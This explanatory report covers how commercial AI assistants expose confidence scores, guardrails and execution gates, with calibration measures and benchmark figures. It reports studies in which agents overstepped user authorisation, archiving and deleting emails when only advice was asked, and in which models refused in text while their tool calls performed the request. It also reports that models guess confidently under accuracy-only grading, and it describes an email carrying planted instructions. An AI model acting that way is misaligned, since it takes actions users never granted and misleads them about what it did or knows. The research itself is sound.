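# What commercial AI assistants reveal about their confidence and permission to act, and what their guardrail products do

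## What do confidence, guardrail and execution gate mean in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product in which a language model, a program trained to predict text, answers requests written in ordinary language. Many assistants can also use tools to search the web, edit files, send email or change database records. An agent is an assistant that carries out a task through a series of such steps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell these systems in several forms. The public uses consumer apps, such as a chat app on a phone. Programmers use a developer API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and get structured data back. A cloud guardrail service checks text or actions for a customer's application. A coding agent writes software and runs commands for a developer.

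Vendors put safeguards around the model at each of these layers, but people use the terms for them loosely. A "confidence score" may apply to a factual claim, an insult or a shell command, and a "guardrail" may be a filter on abusive language or a control that blocks a payment. Following one request from start to finish is the easiest way to separate these meanings.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types into an online shop's assistant: "Cancel my order 123 and tell me the refund rule."

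The shop's software may first pass the customer's message to an input check, which is a type of guardrail. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects input, output or a tool call and can block or change it. A common type is the content filter, which sorts text or images into harm categories such as violence or sexual content and blocks whatever exceeds a set level. The customer's message isn't abusive, so it goes through.

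The language model then writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next position. After "You can return items within", the model might give "30" a probability of 0.90 and "14" a probability of 0.08 (invented figures).

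So far the assistant has only produced text, and the order is still in place. To cancel it, the model has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. Here the call might contain the name of a cancellation function and the number 123. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. Either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more calls.

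A system can include an execution gate, a check that must pass after it receives the call and before it executes the code. The gate can be a fixed rule, a person who clicks "approve", or a reviewer model, which is a separate model call that approves or denies the proposed action. The gate's readable result (allowed, denied, or awaiting approval, perhaps with a risk rating) is the execution-gating state. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses an order cancellation as its example of a call that pauses for a decision.

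A shop has good reason to pause before acting on the customer's opening sentence. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, includes a written policy for a retail agent. The agent must authenticate customers even when they supply a user ID, refuse requests about anyone else's account, and list the details of a cancellation and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Under those rules, the opening sentence is not enough. But the model reads such a policy as text and may fail to follow it, whereas a gate in code runs regardless of what the model has written.

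Once the gate allows the call, the shop's software cancels the order and returns a result. A second call may fetch the refund page. The model writes a reply from the result and the page. An output check then inspects the reply, and may include a grounding check, which tests whether a supplied source text supports the answer. The customer then reads, "I have cancelled order 123. You can return items within 30 days for a full refund."

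Real applications leave out some of these checks or combine them. Microsoft defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls and lists four places where one can act: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Controls on tool calls apply before the agent invokes the tool, according to Microsoft's setup guide. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026), an opinion piece by a head of product for AI security, uses "guardrail" more narrowly, for checks on language. Under Microsoft's wider definition, a guardrail can gate execution without checking permission. For example, a filter for hate speech can stop a proposed tool call, but it doesn't check whether the customer may cancel the order.

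### Four questions

The checks along the path answer different questions, because each compares the assistant's output with something different.

| Question | What the check compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer true? | A claim with the world | Does the shop in fact refund within 30 days? |
| Is the text harmful? | Text with a list of harm categories | Does the message or the reply contain threats or abuse? |
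| Is the answer supported by a source? | A claim with a supplied text | Does the refund page give 30 days? |
| May this action run? | An action with the authority somebody granted | May this person cancel order 123 through this assistant? |

A claim can be supported by its source and still be false if the source is wrong. If the shop cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 last week but left the old page online, that page fully supports the answer "30 days", but the answer is false.

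Permission is separate from all the others, because the text can pass every check even when the user isn't allowed to take the action. If the shop has no execution gate, a former flatmate of the account holder who knows the order number can get the assistant to cancel the order. The request contains nothing harmful, and the reply is polite, gives the refund rule correctly, agrees with the refund page and truthfully reports the cancellation.

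Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give the reason in a compact notation. Harm in content, h(out(a)), depends only on the text the model emits, out(a). A defamatory paragraph is defamatory whoever asked for it. Harm in an action also depends on the authority the action exercises, auth(a), and the authority the user granted, A. The action oversteps when auth(a) is not contained in A. Li and Zhao add provenance, which is whether the controlling instruction came from the user or from an untrusted document. The call that cancels order 123 is the same string for the account holder and for the flatmate, so inspecting the string cannot distinguish the two cases. Li and Zhao also claim that the model never sees the granted authority. That seems too strong, since the user's request, which the model does read, often contains part of the grant.

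*MobileGrail* (2026) sets out a protocol for agents that operate a phone, in which the user's request sets the scope of what the agent may do. Information the agent finds along the way may fill in missing details but may not authorise a new operation. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the address of a hotel booking and add it to the calendar. The agent may take the address from the confirmation email, but if the same email contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not act on it. *MobileGrail* also covers the reverse of the flatmate's case, where the user has authorised an action but it is still harmful. For example, a user can explicitly order a sexually harassing text message and specify its wording and recipient, and sending it remains unsafe.

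Agents can exceed their authorisation even when no impostor is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has also archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for advice. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and specified for each the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions lay outside it. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (1,209 of 6,327, or 19.1%), so completing a task was no evidence that the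 agent had stayed within its authorisation. Tasks in which the overstepping caused no direct safety or privacy harm accounted for 36.6% of all cases, which a check for such harm alone would have missed.

The rate in everyday use probably differs from one in five. The tasks are based on known failures and put the agent under some pressure to overstep. The test environment also deliberately left out access controls that a product might have, so the figures measure what models do without a gate.

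An output filter that checks only the reply can also miss a plainly harmful action, because a model may refuse a request in text while its tool call carries it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found such cases in all six. Even with system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that stressed safety, 219 cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare the same kinds of request in chat and with tools. In some settings, models with tools carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

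### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these checks use a safety classifier, a model trained or prompted to label content or actions as allowed or disallowed. The classifier typically gives each item a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles a disallowed category. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the software blocks any item that scores above it.

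A guardrail can make two kinds of error. Google's machine-learning course illustrates them with a spam filter, where a false positive is a legitimate email that lands in the spam folder and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Moving the threshold usually changes the number of both errors, as Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains. In an invented example, a filter checks 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 20 harmless messages (2%) and misses 15 harmful ones (15%). With the same classifier and a threshold of 0.3, it blocks 60 harmless messages (6%) and misses 5 harmful ones (5%). Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does, so course notes from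 EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, treat the choice as a question about the application rather than the model. In a screening test, for instance, a missed case may be far worse than a false alarm.

Low error rates can mislead when harmful messages are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful and the threshold stays at 0.5. The filter catches 85 of the harmful messages, but with a 2% false positive rate it also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 96% of the messages it blocks are then harmless.

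The same two errors occur at an execution gate, where a false positive holds up a cancellation the account holder wanted and a false negative lets the flatmate's cancellation go through.

### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, so the word means little unless the claim is specified. Confidence in an answer might refer to the claim "the refund window is 30 days", and confidence in a harm label to "this message is a threat". Confidence in an action's safety combines two claims, such as "the customer may cancel order 123" and "cancelling it will cause no damage". A developer may see 0.97 for all three, but they aren't interchangeable, since near-certainty about the refund window doesn't help establish who owns the order.

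Developers most often measure confidence in an answer with the log probability, or logprob, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which a Google Gemini model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The model picks "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214 (about 97.9%), against −4.8219 (0.8%) for "Positive" and −5.6293 (0.4%) for "Negative". The percentages come from exponentiating the logprobs, so a logprob of 0 would mean 100%. The logprob of a longer passage is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Three tokens at 0.9 each, for example, have a joint probability of about 0.73. Long answers therefore get a low joint probability even when every token had a high one, and some developers use the average logprob per token instead.

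A token's probability measures how likely the model is to produce that piece of text next, not whether its claim about the shop's refund window is true. If a model splits its probability between "30" and "thirty", each token gets a lower figure although the claim is the same. A model that learned an outdated rule can also give the wrong number a very high probability. In OpenAI's archived tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), a model judged whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article covered only in part, the model returned "False" for one at 99.14% and "True" for the other at 99.59%. OpenAI interprets such a figure as the model's certainty in its classification, which may still be wrong.

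Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would connect the confidence number to the truth. If a system is calibrated, the claims it holds at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A single response can't show this, so checking it requires counting how many claims were right across a large number of them.

### Computed, returned or shown

The values a system computes have three levels of visibility. Some stay inside the system, where no one outside the vendor can read them. An API returns others to the developer, and a few appear on an ordinary user's screen.

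Token probabilities illustrate the difference. The model must compute them to write anything, but in the interface Dong describes, the developer receives them only after turning on a setting that is off by default. The shop's customer sees only a sentence about refunds, unless the shop's programmers choose to display a number with it.

A harm classifier may compute a fine-grained score while the API returns only a coarse level or the word "blocked", and the customer sees an apology. An execution gate, by contrast, often has to show its state to the customer. When a call needs the customer's consent, the screen has to present the "awaiting approval" state as a yes-or-no question so that the customer can answer it.

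A percentage in the reply itself fits none of these levels. When an assistant writes "I am 90% sure that the refund window is 30 days", the model generates the "90" the same way as the rest of the sentence, and the number need not match any probability that the system computed.

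## Can a user or developer read a model's confidence in its answer?

A developer can read token probabilities from some commercial models, mainly when the model answers without reasoning first. Chat app users ordinarily see none. Each probability applies to a piece of text, so the developer has to work out what the probabilities imply about whether a claim such as "the refund window is 30 days" is true.

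### OpenAI

OpenAI runs two interfaces for text, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, which it recommends for new projects. In Chat Completions, a developer can set `logprobs` to true to receive the log probability of each token in the message's content. A second setting, `top_logprobs`, adds the most likely alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can request 0 to 20 alternatives, but the API sometimes returns fewer. The limit was 5 in December 2023, when OpenAI published its tutorial on the feature.

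To get log probabilities in Responses, the developer adds `message.output_text.logprobs` to the `include` list. Each entry returned contains the token, its bytes, its log probability and a list of alternative tokens, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. The bytes are included because a token may hold only part of a character, such as an emoji, and software needs them to reassemble it.

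Both interfaces attach these probabilities to the text of an answer. In Responses, refusals and requests to click or type on a screen have no probabilities. In Chat Completions, the probabilities cover the message's content, while tool calls are in a separate field. The developer of the online shop's assistant could therefore read a probability for the "30" in the refund sentence, but the documented fields include none for the call that cancels order 123.

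Whether a developer can see logprobs depends on the model and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request whose effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in that guide, have no "none" setting, so they offer no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting. Terra's default effort is medium, so a developer has to switch reasoning off to see the probabilities, which may make the answers worse.

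It is less clear whether the newer GPT-6.2 Astra supports logprobs. OpenAI publishes a sample response from the model in which `logprobs` is null, but the sample request did not enable logprobs, so the field would be null either way.

Developers have also found that the service doesn't always match the API reference. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in the Responses interface. When the request set only `top_logprobs`, the API reported success but returned no logprobs. All four models returned them once the developer added the `include` value. But requests for two or more alternatives per token failed with a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. Another participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still hit the error on GPT-5.4 mini.

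A second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, concerns Structured Outputs, a mode that forces replies into a format the developer specifies. Its opening post describes a developer who wanted logprobs as a rough confidence signal for classification labels but got an empty list whenever the mode was on. This matters because token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the reply is restricted to a few fixed labels. These are users' reports about older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since.

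### Google

Google's Gemini models can return more ready-made figures than OpenAI's. In the standard `generateContent` method, a developer turns on `responseLogprobs` and sets `logprobs` to the number of alternative tokens to see. The reference for LangChain, a third-party programming library, lists a range of 1 to 20 for `logprobs`. The response can then contain a detailed record, `logprobsResult`, and the average log probability of the tokens, `avgLogprobs`. According to the documentation of Geminix, a third-party client for the Gemini API, the record also holds the sum of the log probabilities over all tokens.

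Software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the token in the answer may be an unlikely one that is missing from the list of top candidates. A program that checks only the top candidate could report the probability of a token the assistant never wrote.

Google Cloud describes a higher average as a sign of "a more confident and coherent response". The claim about coherence is safer than the one about confidence, since a fluent sentence with the wrong refund period can also score well. When Google introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, in July 2025, Dong went further and presented it as a view into the model's reasoning. The numbers show which other words the model nearly chose, but not why it chose the one it did.

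Developers' access to token log probabilities (logprobs) from Gemini models has depended on how they connect. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer who called Gemini 2.0 Flash with an ordinary API key reported the error "Logprobs is not supported for the current model." An earlier post in the same thread described a daily quota on Gemini 1.5 Flash that ran out after three calls. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary reported that the logprobs settings do appear in `generateContent` when the developer's software connects through Vertex AI.

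According to the same post, Google's newer Interactions API has no equivalent settings. If Google moves customers to that API without adding the settings, Gemini developers will lose access to a number they can read today.

Google also lists a `groundingMetadata` field beside `avgLogprobs` in its reference for developers of mobile and web apps. Grounding data links parts of an answer to sources, so any score in it would be about whether a source supports a sentence.

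### Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the layer ignores `logprobs` and `top_logprobs` in requests and always returns `logprobs` empty. The layer omits some features of Anthropic's native Messages API, so this doesn't prove that the native API lacks logprobs. But Anthropic directs developers to the native API for other missing features, including summaries of the model's thinking and guaranteed output formats, and not for logprobs. Anthropic therefore probably doesn't expose Claude's token probabilities outside its own systems.

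The layer ignores the request without returning an error. Software that adds up an empty list of logprobs gets 0, which converts to a probability of 100%. A program that doesn't check for missing logprobs could therefore begin to report complete certainty about every answer after a switch from an OpenAI model to Claude. By contrast, a developer who sent the `logprobs` field to Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface got an unknown-field error, as described in the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

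Microsoft and Amazon resell models that other companies built. In July 2025, Microsoft listed both logprob settings as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud. That list predates the GPT-5 models that returned logprobs with reasoning off, so it's weak evidence of what Foundry, Microsoft's current platform for these models, supports now. Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, serves GPT-6 Astra, which AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists with a launch date of 8 September 2026. Astra always reasons, so OpenAI's logprob restriction probably applies there too.

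| Interface | Field | Range or content | Restriction | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` | True or false; 0 to 20 alternatives per token | In the GPT-6 family, only with reasoning effort "none" | 26 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Responses | `message.output_text.logprobs` in `include` | Token, bytes, log probability, alternatives | Same as above | 10 September 2026; restriction 25 November 2026 |
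| Google Cloud, `generateContent` | `avgLogprobs`, `logprobsResult` | Average per token; detailed record with 1 to 20 alternatives | Depends on model and access route | Undated reference |
| Google, Interactions API | No logprob setting, according to LossFunctionary | None | Whole interface | Undated forum post |
| Anthropic, OpenAI-compatible layer | `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` | Ignored in requests, empty in responses | Whole layer | 24 November 2026 |
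| Microsoft, OpenAI reasoning models | `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` | Unsupported | All reasoning models listed at the time | July 2025 |

### Why vendors withhold the numbers

The vendors have given little explanation. A reply to LossFunctionary on Google's developer forum called the missing settings "working as intended" and mentioned that the new interface was streamlined. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduced OpenAI's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which gives no reason for the restriction.

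Everything beyond this is conjecture. OpenAI forbids logprobs in the same list as `temperature` and `top_p`, which control how randomly the software picks tokens. It may therefore have restricted logprobs as part of a general decision to lock the sampling process of reasoning models, without any special concern about confidence.

A forum user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suspected that logprobs expose details OpenAI would rather not show, such as how much a model's output varies between identical requests, and doubted that Responses would ever support them. OpenAI has since documented the feature, and another post in the thread confirms a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano, so the suspicion looks weaker. Another possible motive for withholding logprobs is commercial, since a list of probabilities carries more information than the chosen words alone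 and would help a competitor train a copy of the model.

There is also a technical argument for withholding them, although it too is a guess about motive. A reasoning model first writes a chain of intermediate text, *r*, and then an answer, *a*. The overall probability that it gives that answer is a sum over all the chains it might have written:

P(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) × P(*a* | *r*)

Logprobs on the visible answer would measure only the last factor, and only for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 70% of chains conclude that the refund window is 30 days and 30% conclude that it is 14. Once a chain has ended with "so the window is 30 days", the model may give the token "30" a probability of 0.99. The developer would read 99%, although the model would answer 14 days in about three runs out of ten.

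### From tokens to a whole answer

A single token's probability is p = exp(logprob), so a logprob of −0.0513 means about 0.95. Written out in full, the product for a sequence of *n* tokens is

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens, so the formula is exact even when the tokens aren't independent.

If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, their product is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Adding the logprobs gives the same result, since 20 × −0.0513 = −1.026 and exp(−1.026) is about 0.36. A developer who displayed this number as the assistant's confidence would be telling the customer that the refund rule is probably wrong, even though the model gave every token a high probability.

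Most of the drop comes from length. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.77 and a forty-token answer about 0.13. "30 days" and "You can return any item to us within 30 days of the date on which you received it" make nearly the same claim, but the longer answer scores far lower because the model could have chosen a different word at more points.

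Paraphrase also lowers the sequence probability, because sentences with the same meaning split the probability just as "30" and "thirty" do. The model might equally have written "You have 30 days to send it back". The chance that the model states the claim in some form is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that express it. If ten such sentences have a probability of 0.09 each, the total is 0.90, but the developer sees only the 0.09 for the sentence the model wrote. A sequence probability is therefore a lower bound on how likely the model was to make the claim, and for long answers it can be too low to be useful.

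Averaging, as in Google's `avgLogprobs`, gives the 20-token and 40-token answers the same 0.95 per token. But an average can hide a low probability for the one word that matters. If 19 of the 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token "30" has only 0.30, the average is about 0.93 per token. That looks reassuring, but the answer to the customer's question depends almost entirely on "30", and the model was more likely than not to have written a different token there.

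A developer should therefore look at the tokens that carry the claim, or make the model answer with a single label such as "yes" or "no". The developer can then use the list of alternatives to add up the probabilities of variants that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes". The result is still only the probability that the model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt. It takes measurement to find out whether that probability is higher when the answer is right (see "Does the available confidence track whether the answer is right?").

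When the API returns no logprobs, a developer can still send the same question many times and count the answers. If 18 of 20 replies say 30 days, the model gives that answer about 90% of the time. Counting groups paraphrases of the same claim together. On a reasoning model, it also captures variation between chains of reasoning, which logprobs on a single answer would miss. But it is expensive and imprecise. With 20 replies, the 95% confidence interval for that 90% is roughly 70% to 97%. The developer also can't always get all 20 replies from one request. OpenAI notes that its newer models reject `n`, the setting for the number of answers, and Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts only a value of 1.

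### Percentages in the reply

The customer could also ask the shop's assistant how sure it is. The assistant might reply "I am 90% sure", but the model can write that sentence without looking up a stored probability. After "I am", the next token might be "90" with a probability of 0.4, "95" with 0.3 or "80" with 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). If the customer asked again, she might see "95" instead of "90", even though nothing the model had learned about refunds had changed.

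The 0.4 is only the probability that the model picks "90" at that point in the sentence, and the reply does not give the probability that the refund claim is true.

Developers can make a written percentage look more official than it is. OpenAI's Structured Outputs lets them require a reply with named fields, which could include a "confidence" field holding a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI promises only that the reply will match the format. The model still generates the number as text, but on a dashboard it would look the same as a figure that software had calculated from logprobs.

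A percentage written by a model can still be useful. Training could teach the model to write high numbers when it tends to be right and low ones when it tends to be wrong, much as a weather forecaster learns to say "70% chance of rain" without a gauge that measures it. Users would then have reason to trust the number because of its track record.

### What the chat apps show

The standard chat screens of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot have not shown a computed probability beside each answer. This could change with any update, because vendors redesign these screens often and a company can show a number in its own app that it keeps out of its API. The apps do show other signals that a reader may take for confidence.

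Citations are the most common signal. A link after a sentence about refunds shows the customer where to look, and it may make the sentence seem more certain. The web citation data that OpenAI sends to developers contains the page's address and title, a type label, and the positions in the answer where the citation begins and ends. It has no field for how strongly the page supports the sentence. OpenAI's file search results include a score between 0 and 1, but that score measures how relevant a file is to the search.

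Gemini has also offered a button that checks an answer against Google Search. The check runs after the model has written its text and compares the statements with web pages. A customer can learn from a matching page that a source agrees with the answer, but not how close the model came to writing "14" instead. The search result and the model's confidence can easily disagree, for example when the model was nearly undecided but happened to pick the number on the shop's page.

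Some products display a summary of the model's reasoning, and Anthropic can return summarised thinking to developers through its native API. A summary may mention reasons for doubt, such as two pages giving different refund periods. However, it doesn't rate the model's confidence on a scale, and a model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. A customer who reads "I checked the policy and confirmed the period" would still need to verify that statement.

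The general warning near the text box that the assistant can make mistakes gives the least information about any particular answer, because it stays the same whether the assistant is adding two and two or guessing the refund policy of a shop that has just changed its rules.

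## Does the available confidence track whether the answer is right?

The available confidence tracks whether the answer is right to some extent. The token probabilities and written percentages that developers can get often separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but most are too high to be read as probabilities. Separating right answers from wrong ones is a different property from matching the share of answers that are right, and checking either requires counting right and wrong answers.

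### Scoring a confidence number

Calibration means that P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* at every value of *p*. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out this requirement in 1982, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recount in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Suppose the shop's assistant answers ten questions and attaches to each answer its confidence that the answer is right (invented figures).

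| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share rightᵦ − mean confidenceᵦ|

Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.20, so the assistant's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. Real data rarely fall on three exact values, so researchers sort answers into bands, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and the result depends somewhat on the bands they choose. Some instead report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Here it is about 0.21.

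The Brier score needs no bands. It compares each confidence *c* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The ten answers score 0.251, where lower is better. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 an assistant would score by saying "50%" every time, which would give no information about which answers are right.

Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not help identify wrong answers. Six of the ten answers are right, so an assistant that attached 60% to all of them would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't show which four are wrong. Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting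 half. The flat 60% scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the figures in the table score 0.69.

Ten answers are far too few to test whether the assistant's confidence tracks its accuracy. Even if its stated 95% confidence were exactly right, four answers given at that level would include at least one error about 19% of the time.

### From multiple choice to semantic entropy

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported encouraging early results. One of its methods, P(True), has a model propose an answer and then asks it whether that answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". It applies to the claim rather than to one particular wording, so a long answer doesn't automatically get a low number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a less encouraging summary of the research since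 then. Token probabilities can be well calibrated on some multiple-choice tasks, but not consistently across settings, and they may be less reliable for recent reasoning models.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on questions with the options A to D. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, made it less so. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces calibration. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*) over real text, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to text *x*. If the model's high probabilities were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce that average, so training tends to remove the excess. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead and has no such tendency.

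Multiple choice also avoids the problem of paraphrase, which ordinary answers don't. Farquhar and colleagues addressed it in 2024 with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. Software first samples several answers to the same question. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "30 days" and "you have thirty days to return it" form one group. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group, *p*ₖ, goes into the standard formula for entropy:

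*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

If seven of ten replies give 30 days and three give 14, the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different periods. If the replies weren't grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "30 days" would also score 2.30.

High semantic entropy is a reason to distrust an answer, but low entropy shows only that the model answers consistently, and it may be consistently wrong. The step that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes.

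### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, give a two-part explanation of why models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument starts with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

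The theorem behind that title concerns a specific kind of calibration, in which a model's probabilities over whole texts match the texts people write. An assistant that says "I don't know" to every obscure birthday question departs from that pattern, and users would want it to. Losing some of this calibration in post-training may therefore do no harm. A percentage attached to an answer should still match how often such answers are right, which is a different sense of calibration.

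The second part of the argument concerns the benchmarks developers use to compare models after pretraining. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

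Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A guess then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a target of 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% likely to be right would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one at 90% would expect to gain 0.6.

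The version that appeared in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

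*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument but also attributes the problem to training on human feedback, which can reward confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right. It argues that using language models as graders makes the problem worse.

The arithmetic behind the grading argument is sound, and the SimpleQA results show that the incentive exists. They don't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from it. Measuring that would require training similar models under different grading rules. The incentive also explains less about written percentages. Humanity's Last Exam asks for both an answer and a confidence but ranks models only by accuracy, so a model can guess and write "10%" beside the guess without losing a point. Most models tested on it still write high percentages.

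### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is correct. When the benchmark came out in January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

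By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 25.3% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 50%. On 24 November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page answered 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39%. The top accuracy had more than doubled, while the top model's calibration error had fallen by about a fifth. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly, with a much lower calibration error of 20%. The page lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, but no calibration error.

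The table shows one model from each of four vendors. The figures match the November leaderboard, and the model names come from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, which draws on Scale's data from May 2026. The last column adds accuracy and RMS error. The RMS error is at least as large as the difference between a model's average stated confidence and its accuracy, so the average stated confidence can't be higher than this sum.

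| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

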